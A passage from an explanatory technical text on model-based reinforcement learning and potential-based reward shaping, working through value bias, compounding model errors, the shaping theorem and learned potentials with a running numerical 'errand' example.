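Lin and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the learned policy close to the actions the planner took. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code, and they report large improvements over TD-MPC2, especially on the humanoid tasks. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, had addressed the same mismatch by keeping the planner close to the learned policy instead. Lin and colleagues object that this restricts exploration. When learning from fixed recordings, Sikchi and colleagues also score each plan with several models and subtract a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement, so the planner is less likely to choose a plan because one model scored it too highly.

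Value estimates can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports an experiment on a dog-running task in which TD-MPC2's value function was applied to the behaviour of a much stronger policy. When TD-MPC2 had been trained without its planner, it gave almost the same low value to every episode. When it had been trained with the planner, its estimates were still too low but much more accurate, probably because the planner's random samples had taken the agent to better states. This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, who compared the estimates with the returns of TD-MPC2's own learned policy.

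*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the same gap. Much of TD-MPC2's performance on difficult movement tasks comes from planning, and its learned policy is considerably weaker than the planner. The value at the end of each simulated plan therefore predicts the return the weaker policy would get from there. On the errand, suppose the learned policy finishes the claim from s2 only one time in five. An accurate value for that policy is 1.8, below the 2.47 that a two-step planner needs. The planner therefore doesn't start the errand, even though it would finish the claim every time if it got to s2.

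### Models that drift

Each simulated step starts from the previous simulated state, so the model's errors accumulate. If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right and the simulation never recovers from a mistake, a 16-step simulation is entirely correct 85% of the time, and a 1,000-step simulation almost never is. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) gives a worst-case limit on the resulting error for a task of H steps without discounting. If the model's probabilities for the next state are off by a total of ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best achievable return in the model differs from the best achievable return in the real task by at most εH(H − 1)/2. For ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.45 over 10 steps and 49.5 over 100, so it grows about a hundredfold when the task is ten times as long.

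This is a reason to keep simulations short and to start them from real states, as DreamerV3 does. The value estimate then has to account for rewards that come after the simulation ends. Another approach is to train separate models that predict the result of two, three or more actions without predicting the states in between. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proves a tighter bound on value errors for such models, provided their prediction errors grow slowly with the number of actions.

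Dreamer 4's world model is accurate enough for a person to play inside it, and it handled 14 of 16 test activities, such as building a wall or fighting a monster. But it uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. A planner could exploit such errors by finding actions that make an iron pickaxe appear in the simulation. As safeguards, Hafner and colleagues penalize the policy for moving far from recorded human behaviour and train the world model on ordinary recordings as well as successful ones. They found the ordinary recordings necessary to avoid "optimistic generations", which a model trained mainly on successes would tend to produce.

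The world model therefore learns from a uniform sample of the recordings, so successes are as rare in its training data as in ordinary play. The agent, however, imitates only sequences that complete one of the tasks.

### When the reward has gone

A value estimate summarises past experience, so it can stay the same after the reward it predicts is gone. Suppose the employer stops paying claims after the agent has learned the correct values. A two-step planner still uses V(s2) = 9, so it calculates a score of 5.29 for starting and accepts the immediate loss of 2.

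The agent corrects the error as gradually as it learned the value. With a learning rate of 1, the first unpaid errand lowers V(s3) to 0 and the second lowers V(s2) to 0, so the two-step planner refuses the third. An agent that relies on its stored value for starting, without planning, runs four unpaid errands before it stops. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two-step planner runs 25 unpaid errands, for a total loss of 50.

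Background planning can shorten this process. After one unpaid errand, a Dyna agent can update its model of the last step, then use simulated experience to correct its value estimates back to s0. If the agent learns of the new payment policy from a memo and updates its model, a planner that looks four steps ahead refuses the errand immediately. A two-step planner with the same updated model still starts the errand, because its simulation ends at s2, before the missing payment, and its value estimate for s2 is out of date.

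The opposite change is harder to recover from. If the employer starts paying again, an agent that now refuses won't find out unless it explores or hears of the change.

### When deeper search can replace better prediction

Sikchi and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning n steps ahead with an imperfect model and imperfect values:

J∗ − J ≤ 2/(1 − γⁿ) × [C + εₚ/2 + γⁿεᵥ]

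J∗ is the best possible expected return and J is the agent's. Every value estimate is within εᵥ of the optimal value, and the plan the agent finds scores within εₚ of the best plan available in its model. C covers errors in the model:

C = εₘ × [R_max(0 + γ + 2γ² + … + (n − 1)γⁿ⁻¹) + nγⁿV_max]

Here εₘ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, measured as total variation distance. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and value estimates lie between 0 and V_max.

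With an exact model and a perfect search, only the value error remains, and the limit is 2γⁿεᵥ/(1 − γⁿ). The proof assumes that the agent carries out all n steps before it plans again, but most planners replan after every step. A limit for those planners follows from a result that Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) use in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Looking n steps ahead leads to the same choice as looking one step ahead with values that have been through n − 1 Bellman updates. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the one-step limit of 2γεᵥ/(1 − γ) becomes 2γⁿεᵥ/(1 − γ).

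The table shows both limits for γ = 0.9 when every value estimate is within 1 of the truth and the model is exact.

| Steps ahead | Largest loss if the agent completes each plan | Largest loss if it replans every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

These figures are worst-case losses, and some are too high to guarantee anything. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10, so a loss of 18 is impossible anyway. The higher figures in the last column don't show that replanning is harmful, because the table assumes an exact model. In practice, replanning lets the agent correct for errors in the model.

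The limit is less informative about how deep to search with an imperfect model. If V_max takes its largest possible value, R_max/(1 − γ), the model's contribution is 2γεₘR_max/(1 − γ)² for every n. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and εₘ = 0.01, that is 1.8 whether the agent looks one step ahead or 20. The formula can help someone decide whether to use a model, but it doesn't show the depth at which the model's errors outweigh the benefit of looking further.

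Deeper search can therefore make up for poor value estimates when the model is accurate and there is enough computation for the extra steps. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise treats each extra step of lookahead as one more round of improvement to the value estimate at the end. In its simple control problem, any non-negative starting estimate leads to a stable controller once the lookahead is long enough. On the errand, a four-step search achieves in one decision what the TD learner needed four episodes to do.

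Deeper search is less able to replace value estimates when rewards are sparse, because without those estimates the extra steps gain nothing until the search reaches the reward. The number of plans also grows exponentially with depth. With ten actions available at each step, there are 10,000 plans of four steps and 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps. A planner that can examine only a small sample may miss the plan that leads to the reward, and a value estimate that rises along the way is then much more useful than a few extra steps of search. Deeper search also doesn't help if the model predicts a reward that no longer exists.

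Many systems train a policy to move gradually towards the planner's choices, but Efroni and colleagues show that this can make the policy worse. Their example is a tightrope walker who does best by crossing confidently, acceptably by staying off the rope, and badly by stepping on and hesitating. For plans of more than one step, only a complete switch to the new policy guarantees an improvement in every environment.

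The errand has the same structure. Suppose an agent that used to give up in every state now follows the planner's choice in each state with probability α, and otherwise gives up and gets 0. Its expected return is α(−2 + 7.29α³), which is positive only if α is above about 0.65. At α = 0.5, the return is −0.54, so an agent that has moved halfway towards the correct plan does worse than one that always gives up.

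## Reward shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

The reward for the errand took four episodes to affect the agent's decision to start. Reward shaping can shorten this delay, for example by giving the agent an extra reward as soon as it reaches s1, but the agent may then learn to collect the extra reward instead of doing the task.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper of the same name, and reduces the problem to a short corridor. The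 agent receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total. Without discounting, an agent that keeps doing this eventually collects more than the reward for reaching the goal.

### A bonus for going in circles

The errand needs only one change to produce the same failure. Suppose the agent can walk back from s1 to s0 for free, and the designer pays a bonus of 4 on each arrival at s1. Starting now gives an immediate reward of −2 + 4 = 2. With γ = 0.9, the agent can do one of two things:

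- **Finish the errand:** 2 + 7.29 = 9.29
- **Loop between s0 and s1 forever:** 2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + … = 2/0.19 = 10.53

With the shaping rewards included, looping earns a higher return than submitting the claim, so the agent never submits it. Under the task's own rewards, the agent loses 2 every other step and gains nothing, for a return of −10.53.

A smaller bonus would have worked here. Any bonus between 2 and about 3.71 makes the first step immediately attractive and still leaves finishing better than looping endlessly. But the upper limit depends on the task. At γ = 0.99 it falls to about 2.20, and without discounting, every bonus above 2 makes endless looping the best policy.

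A bonus can also mislead an agent that cannot loop. If the employer pays only 2, starting is worth −2 + 2 × 0.729 = −0.54, so the agent should refuse. With a bonus of 3, starting is worth 2.46, and the agent runs an errand that loses money.

### The shaping theorem

In both cases, the agent gets a bonus for reaching s1 and never has to give it back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can avoid the problem by deriving the extra rewards from a potential Φ, a number assigned to each state that says how promising it is. For a step from s to s′, the extra reward is

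F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent generally gains extra reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. By the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without the extra rewards for any potential, good or bad.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an episode that visits the states S₀, S₁, …, S_N. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

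[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(S_N) − Φ(S_N₋₁)]

The first bracket contains +γΦ(S₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(S₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every state between the first and the last, which leaves

γᴺΦ(S_N) − Φ(S₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(S₀) remains. It also remains alone when the interaction never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γᴺ shrinks to zero. The agent can't change the state it starts from, so the extra rewards change the return of every possible course of action by the same amount. Averaging over chance gives, for every policy,

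Q_Φ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

V_Φ(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where Q_Φ and V_Φ are the values with shaping. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that shaping leaves the advantage of every action exactly as it was. Klassen points out that the theorem therefore protects near-optimal policies too. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return with shaping also falls 0.1 short without it.

In the version of the errand where the agent can walk back, let Φ(s1) = 4 and let every other state have a potential of 0. The shaped reward is then −2 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.6 for starting and 0 − 4 = −4 for walking back. The discounted total for one loop is 1.6 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2, the same as without shaping. The step from s1 to s2 also has a reward of −4, so finishing is worth 1.6 − 3.6 + 7.29 = 5.29, as it was before shaping. The agent still gets an early reward for starting, but the discounted penalty for leaving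 s1 cancels the 3.6 that shaping added.

The formula must use the same discount factor as the agent. Leaving it out makes the extra reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is equivalent to adding a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every arrival. With γ = 0.9 and Φ(s1) = 40, the bonus for reaching s1 is 4, and the agent goes back to looping.

### When other extra rewards are safe

Ng and colleagues also prove that only potential-based rewards are certain to be safe when the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves or what rewards the task gives. For any other kind of extra reward, there is some task in which it makes a suboptimal policy look optimal.

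Some extra rewards that don't come from a potential are still harmless in some tasks. For example, a plain bonus of 3 for arriving at s1 is safe on the original errand, even with the way back. If the employer pays 4 instead of 10, the errand is worth 0.92 without the bonus, so it is still worth doing. Adding the bonus makes finishing worth 3.92 and looping worth 5.26, so looping becomes the better choice. A designer can choose a safe plain bonus if they know the payment, but otherwise they need a potential.

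Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which changes are safe when the environment is fixed and known. A new reward function R₂ keeps the same optimal actions if there is a function Ψ over states such that, for every state and action,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal originally and for no others. The bonus of 3 on the original errand passes, with Ψ(s0) = 8.29 and Ψ(s1) = 8.1. Starting gives 1 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.29, which equals Ψ(s0), and walking back gives 0.9 × 8.29 = 7.46, which is less than Ψ(s1). But to apply this test, the designer must already know the optimal actions, and in that case there is little left for the agent to learn. A potential needs no such check.

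Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also preserves the optimal policy, but it can change the behaviour of an agent that isn't strictly optimal. For example, an agent might choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage under the optimal policy and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Refusing the errand has an advantage of −5.29, so with β = 0.2 the agent refuses 26% of the time. If the designer doubles all the rewards, it refuses 11% of the time. Potential-based shaping leaves the figure at 26%, because it doesn't change advantages. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only other kind of change that preserves such an agent's behaviour is moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the action's average reward.

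### The ideal potential

The theorem allows any potential, so the designer is free to choose one that makes learning easy. Ng and colleagues' suggestion was to approximate the optimal value function V∗. The errand, without the way back, shows why. Let Φ be the true value of each state, with 0 for the end of the episode:

| Step | Task reward | Extra reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, refuse | 0 | 0 − 5.29 = −5.29 | −5.29 |
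| s0, start | −2 | 7.29 − 5.29 = +2 | 0 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 | 8.1 − 8.1 = 0 | 0 |
| s2 to s3 | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| s3 to the end | +10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

The extra reward of 2 cancels the penalty for starting the errand, so starting now gives a reward of 0. Refusing used to give 0 and now gives −5.29. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore starts the errand. It doesn't need to estimate values, search ahead or weigh later rewards, because the shaped reward already includes everything that follows from the choice.

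The result is general. With Φ = V∗, the average shaped reward for an action is

E[r + γV∗(s′)] − V∗(s) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s)

which is the action's advantage under the best policy. It is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. The expression inside is also the TD error of a critic whose values are exactly right, so a perfect critic and a perfect potential produce the same number. (The later section on the brain covers a proposal that pleasure works as a potential.)

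In a random environment, this holds only on average. If the employer pays half of all claims, V∗(s3) = 5, and the last step gives a shaped reward of +5 when the claim succeeds and −5 when it fails, so an agent that judges by a single attempt can still draw the wrong conclusion.

A designer who knew V∗ would have no need to train the agent, so practical potentials are rough guesses at it. Klassen describes one that Ng and colleagues tested on a square grid, where the agent starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite one. Every step costs 1, there is no discounting, and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. A move towards the goal therefore makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, and a natural guess at the value of a state is

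Φ(s) = −(squares from the goal)/0.8

Away from the walls, an attempt to move towards the goal earns an average shaped reward of −1 + 0.8/0.8 = 0, and an attempt to move away earns −2 on average. The guess does not account for walls and corners, but the agent still gets nearly correct feedback on every step. Ng and colleagues also tried half this potential, to test shaping when the guess is badly off in scale.

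A second test added four flags that the agent had to pick up in order. The potential was −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps to the goal. Picking up a flag raises the potential by t/5, which earns the agent a reward. The state records which flags the agent has, so it can't earn the reward again by returning to the same square. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals substantially shortened learning.

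For the errand, the potential can be even less accurate, because starting has a higher immediate shaped reward than refusing whenever Φ(s1) is above 2.22. A one-step planner's value estimate has to exceed the same threshold. Later sections cover potentials learned from data and pseudo-rewards, which are used to train separate subtasks.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping can't change which policy is best, so it can only affect how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for common learning methods, shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates.

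He compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the extra rewards and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives only the task's rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both have the same experiences. As long as their estimates have changed by the same amount so far, the next TD error is the same for both:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The two potentials come from the extra reward for the shaped agent and from the initial values of s′ and s for the other agent. Both agents therefore make the same correction, and by induction all their later corrections match too. Their estimates for any action in state s always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action looks best.

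On the errand with Φ(s1) = 4, a shaped learner whose estimates start at zero gets a target of −2 + 3.6 + 0 = 1.6 the first time it starts the errand. An unshaped learner that initially values s1 at 4 gets the same target, −2 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.6.

The equivalence holds only if the agent chooses actions based on the differences between its value estimates. Greedy selection meets this condition, as do the usual exploration methods, such as taking a random action in a fixed share of steps. Wiewiora extends the result to other TD methods and to eligibility traces.

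So a potential works like an initial estimate of how good each state is, which experience gradually replaces. The agent's goal is the same with or without shaping. This also fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge into the initial values and reserve reward for the goal. Wiewiora recommends that designers who store value estimates in a table simply initialize it with the potential. Setting initial values is harder when a neural network produces them, so the extra rewards remain useful in that case.

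Shaping also does not correct for heavy discounting. At γ = 0.5, the errand is worth −0.75. With Φ(s1) = 8.1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the first step yields a shaped reward of 2.05, so a learner may well try the errand. Leaving s1 then subtracts 8.1. Once the learner has learned the full consequences, it stops choosing the errand, which is optimal under its objective.

An agent that plans exhaustively with its own model also gains little from shaping. Grześ considers R-max, which assumes that any state it hasn't sampled enough is extremely valuable, then solves its model exactly to decide where to go. Solving the model already accounts for all later rewards, so potentials affect the agent's choices only on unfamiliar states, because the planned route ends there. The designer can use those potentials to steer the agent towards the more promising unfamiliar states. Grześ proves that R-max keeps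 its optimistic exploration if those potentials are not negative and the task's real terminal states have a potential of zero.

### What happens at the end of an episode

The cancellation in the proof leaves γᴺΦ(S_N), the discounted potential of the last state. The agent's actions determine which state comes last, so a nonzero potential there can change its choice. In the errand example, a designer might set Φ to the true values everywhere except the state after refusal, which gets 6 because an evening at home looks pleasant. Refusing then earns a shaped return of 0.9 × 6 − 5.29 = +0.11, while starting still earns 0, so the agent refuses and gives up the errand's true value of 5.29.

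Grześ gives a starker example with two possible endings. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Apart from terms common to both, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it chooses the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.10. He had earlier proposed dropping the extra reward from the final step, but that doesn't help in general, because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. The reliable rule is that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends.

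The rule matters in practice because designers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps. The state where an episode stops counts as terminal for that episode, even if the agent would normally continue from there, so its potential has to be zero. When another episode passes through the same state, the usual potential applies.

The same leftover term is useful in a planner. With shaped rewards, a planner that simulates n steps scores each plan as in the previous section, but with Φ(sₙ), the potential of the last simulated state, in place of the value estimate. It also subtracts Φ(s₀), which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every plan. The potential should be zero where the task really ends, but not where a simulation stops before then, because Φ(sₙ) is the only information the planner has about what follows.

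### Potentials that change over time

Designers often revise a potential while the agent is learning, for example because the potential is itself an estimate that improves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. The potential that the agent gives up on leaving a state is then the one it received on entering, and the sum cancels as before.

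If the potential changes over time, the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the potential that state had when the agent arrived. Suppose that on the errand with the way back, Φ(s1) is 4 when the agent arrives and falls to 1 before it leaves. If the designer subtracts 1 on leaving, one loop loses 2 in the original reward but gains 3.6 − 0.9 = 2.7 in shaping, for a net gain of 0.7. If this happens on every visit, the agent again has a reason to loop. Subtracting the original 4 instead brings the shaping total to zero, so the loop loses 2, as it would without shaping.

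Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent can settle on a policy while the potential is still changing, which researchers had assumed was impossible. They tested this with random potentials that never stabilised. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one isn't equivalent to a set of initial values, because initial values can't reflect later changes. The designer can keep influencing what the agent explores throughout training.

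In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied potentials to exploration bonuses, which many systems give an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Such a bonus can distract an agent in the same way as the bonus on s1. Forbes and colleagues converted the bonus into a potential-based form, which kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy in two small test environments. It also sped up training in some cases.

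The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Devlin and Kudenko show that shaping still preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. But a game can have several equilibria, some much better than others, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach.

### An unchanged goal and an unfinished learner

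The theorem concerns the best policy, and an agent may stop learning long before it finds that policy. Consider a greedy learner on the errand without the way back. Its estimates start at zero and its learning rate is 1, as in the first episodes described earlier. The table gives its estimate for starting under two potentials:

| After episode | Φ = 4 at s1 only | Φ = 4 at s1, s2 and s3 |
|---|---|---|
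| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −2 | 1.24 |
| 3 | (refuses) | 0.92 |
| 4 | (refuses) | 5.29 |

With the potential at s1 only, the agent loses 4 on leaving s1 and learns this in the first episode. In the second, its target for starting is 1.6 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2, so it stops. By then it has learned that s2 leads to the payment, but its estimate for s1 doesn't yet reflect this. The agent needed four episodes, and the shaping kept it going for only two. Using the same potential on all three states also satisfies the theorem, but the agent's estimate then never falls below zero, and it learns the true value.

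A misleading potential does worse. With Φ(s1) = −4, the first start earns −5.6, and a greedy agent never tries again. Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, initial values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Optimistic initial values keep the growth polynomial if the environment has no randomness. By his equivalence, a potential that is too low can make learning slower than no shaping at all.

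Even the ideal potential, Φ = V∗, doesn't guarantee fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested it on a 25-by-25 grid with a single reward at the goal. Agents whose initial estimates were all 1, or all −1, failed to converge within 100,000 training steps, while an agent that started from 0 converged quickly.

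Both failures occur because optimal actions earn 0 and others earn less. If every estimate begins at 1, each action earns less than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If every estimate begins at −1, a poor action that earns slightly less than 0 looks better than any untried action, so the agent repeats it. The same happens in the errand with the ideal potential and initial estimates of −10. If the agent happens to refuse first, its estimate for refusing rises to −5.29 and it keeps refusing. Müller and Kudenko conclude that the best initial value is just below 0, so that an optimal action earns more than this value and even the mildest mistake earns less.

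They express this as a condition on the first update. When all estimates equal Q₀, an action's estimate rises if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is below. The designer can meet this condition without changing the initial estimates by adding a constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. This raises each shaped reward by b, except on steps that end the episode, where the added amount is −b/(γ − 1), or 100b when γ = 0.99. If b is positive, the agent is drawn towards any ending, good or bad. If b is negative, it avoids even the goal until further learning corrects its estimates. The method is therefore less suitable for short episodes or for tasks where it matters a great deal which ending the agent reaches.

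Discounting also distorts the signal when progress comes in small steps. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of 4 earns an extra reward of 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4, and a step in the right direction still earns a negative extra reward if it raises the potential by less than about 0.44. Negative potentials cause the opposite problem. At a potential of −4, staying still earns +0.4, and a step that makes things slightly worse still earns a smaller positive reward. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids both problems. The errors cancel over a whole episode, as the theorem requires, but a learner that judges actions by their first few rewards can act on these errors for a long time.

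## Learning the shaping signal from experience and from pretrained models

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, but an agent that already had it would have nothing left to learn. A usable potential has to be easier to obtain, and an agent can take one from the value estimates it is still learning, the solution to a simpler task, or the judgments of a pretrained model.

### The agent's own estimates

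Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimates as the potential:

Φ(s) = η maxₐ Q(s, a)

The number η (eta) sets the strength of the shaping. For a step from s to s′ with reward r, the Q-learning target becomes

r + γ(1 + η) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − η maxₐ′ Q(s, a′)

The designer chooses only η and changes one line of an existing program. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table, the estimates converge if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). State values converge to V∗/(1 + η). Shaping doesn't change the advantages, so the best policy also stays the same. The upper limit on η is only about 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

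Wiewiora showed that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to starting with different initial values. This potential changes at every update, and Adamczyk and colleagues prove that no fixed potential produces the same updates. But it contains no outside knowledge. If all the estimates start at zero, the shaping also starts at zero, and a greedy agent still avoids the errand after its first attempt.

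What the method can change is the speed of learning. For one-step learning of state values, Adamczyk and colleagues show that it is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing all rewards by 1 + η. On the errand, an agent that keeps starting with a learning rate of 0.5 needs six episodes before its estimate for starting becomes positive. With η = 1, it needs four, the same as an unshaped agent with a learning rate of 1. (This η is far above the proven limit, but the errand is simple enough for the estimates to converge anyway.)

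When an agent learns action values, the shaped update also keeps the differences between actions at full size, although smaller rewards would normally shrink them. With η = 1, the learned value of s0 falls from 5.29 to 2.645, but refusing is still 5.29 worse than starting. Larger differences relative to the values may help a neural network with noisy estimates rank actions correctly.

In a 7-by-7 grid with sparse rewards and γ = 0.8, the best η was about three times the proven limit and reduced the number of updates by roughly 20%. Adamczyk and colleagues also added the method to DQN, a standard deep Q-learning program, and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance. With the best of six nonzero settings for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, including five where they improved by more than 100%,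 and fell in six.

Choosing the best of six settings using the same runs that supply the scores makes the method look better than it is. Across all games, η ≈ 2 worked best, about 400 times the proven limit for the discount factor used, so the convergence proof doesn't explain the result. Every setting had the same learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain a better-tuned learning rate would have produced without shaping.

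### Solving an easier version first

A simplified task can carry information from the reward back to earlier states much faster than the full task. Marthi (2007) learned potentials from an abstract version of a task that replaced single states with groups of states and single actions with multi-step behaviours. Grześ and Kudenko (2010) had the agent learn values on a coarse grid while it learned the real task on a fine one, and used the coarse values as the potential.

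On the errand, the agent could treat s1, s2 and s3 as a single state, "claim pending". After one completed errand, it knows that it spent three steps there and received 10 on the last. If it models this as a one-in-three chance of payment at each step, the value of the pending state satisfies

V = 10/3 + (2/3) × 0.9V

so V ≈ 8.33. The true values of the three states are 8.1, 9 and 10, so this is a good guess. The agent has it after one episode, while one-step TD learning needs three to get all three values right, even with a learning rate of 1.

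Suppose the agent now uses 8.33 as the potential of all three states. With a learning rate of 1 and initial estimates of zero, its estimate for starting the errand is 5.5 after the first shaped episode, never falls below 4, and reaches 5.29 in the fourth. This crude potential keeps the agent running the errand until it has learned the exact values.

The simplification has to keep states separate when the difference between them matters. If the agent also groups s1 with the state it reaches by throwing the form away, both states get the same potential, and shaping can't steer the agent from one to the other.

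### Asking a model which picture is closer to the goal

Coarse values still depend on the agent having reached the reward at least once. A pretrained model can recognise progress before that. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, need only a sentence describing the goal and pictures of the task. Their method works as follows:

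1. The agent explores without guidance and stores images of what happens.
2. The program picks random pairs of images and asks a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, which image is closer to the goal.
3. A smaller network learns to give each image a score u, so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is exp(uᵢ)/(exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)).
4. The program squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential, with 0 for terminal states.
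5. It recalculates all stored shaped rewards with the new potential, trains the agent further and returns to step 2.

The upper limit of 0.9 is below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so a step that ends the episode at the goal has a positive shaped reward even after the potential of the state it leaves is subtracted.

Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, four from the Meta-World collection and three in a cluttered kitchen. They compared it with the sparse reward alone, with a dense reward written by people, and with RL-VLM-F, which learns a score in much the same way but uses it directly as a reward. They trained each method five times on each task.

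The learned potential sped up learning compared with the sparse reward on every task, and on the button-pressing task it also beat the human-written reward. RL-VLM-F did about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others. If its model overrates a state in which the gripper hovers near the button, the agent earns that score again at every step it stays there. With a potential, the agent instead gets the credit once, when it enters the state, and loses it when it leaves.

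Müller and Kudenko used models small enough to run on one graphics processor, and the models' judgments were often poor. The models chose the right image 59% of the time for pressing a button and 55% for opening a window. For opening a door and opening a drawer, they were right slightly less than half the time, no better than always choosing the first image, and the potential helped only a little. On the kitchen tasks they were right 60% to 75% of the time, but learning was slower and less reliable because the tasks were harder.

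Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a simulated judge on the door task and fixed how often it was right, to separate accuracy from difficulty. More accurate judgments led to faster learning. When every judgment was wrong, agents at first did worse than those with only the sparse reward, but they still learned the task and later overtook them. A potential that points away from the goal can't help by guiding the agent there. Müller and Kudenko suggest that it makes exploration more efficient. If so, some of the gain with real judgments may also come from exploration.

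*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated queries to a large model. Frozen pretrained networks encode two camera images and a description of the goal, and a small trained network turns the encodings into a score. The training data came from 24 simulated robot tasks that already had dense rewards. The small network was trained to rank pairs of moments in the same order as those rewards, since the order matters more than the exact numbers.

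On new recordings of the same tasks, the network ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of their range. When it had trained only on opening a drawer and was tested on closing one, its accuracy fell from 93% to 51%. Much of this drop occurred because the true reward for closing is almost always zero when the robot moves at random, while the predicted score keeps varying. On expert recordings, the predicted order was still fairly close to the true one.

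Krack and colleagues then trained agents on eight of the original tasks, with a reward for success and the score as the potential. On most tasks, only agents with the human-written dense reward or the learned potential succeeded, and no agent solved the assembly task. The network had learned from the dense rewards for these same tasks, so the experiment shows that it can recover a known reward from images, but is weaker evidence that it could supply a potential for a task nobody has written a reward for.

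### When the model can't see everything

Krack and colleagues warn that the shaping theorem doesn't apply to their score, because the score depends on camera images rather than the full state. An image may miss something that matters, such as whether the gripper is holding an object when the arm blocks the view. They suggest giving the model a memory so that its score can reflect earlier images.

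The cancellation in the theorem's proof suggests that the risk is narrower than this. If a picture of the desk looks the same in s1, s2 and s3, all three states get the same potential. The guarantee still holds, but the agent gets no signal of progress between them. It fails when the agent loses a different score on leaving a state than it gained on arriving. This could happen if the two scores came from different cameras. If the agent can walk back from s1 to s0, and s1 scores 4 on arrival and 1 on departure, each loop again yields a net gain of 0.7.

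### Replay buffers and critics

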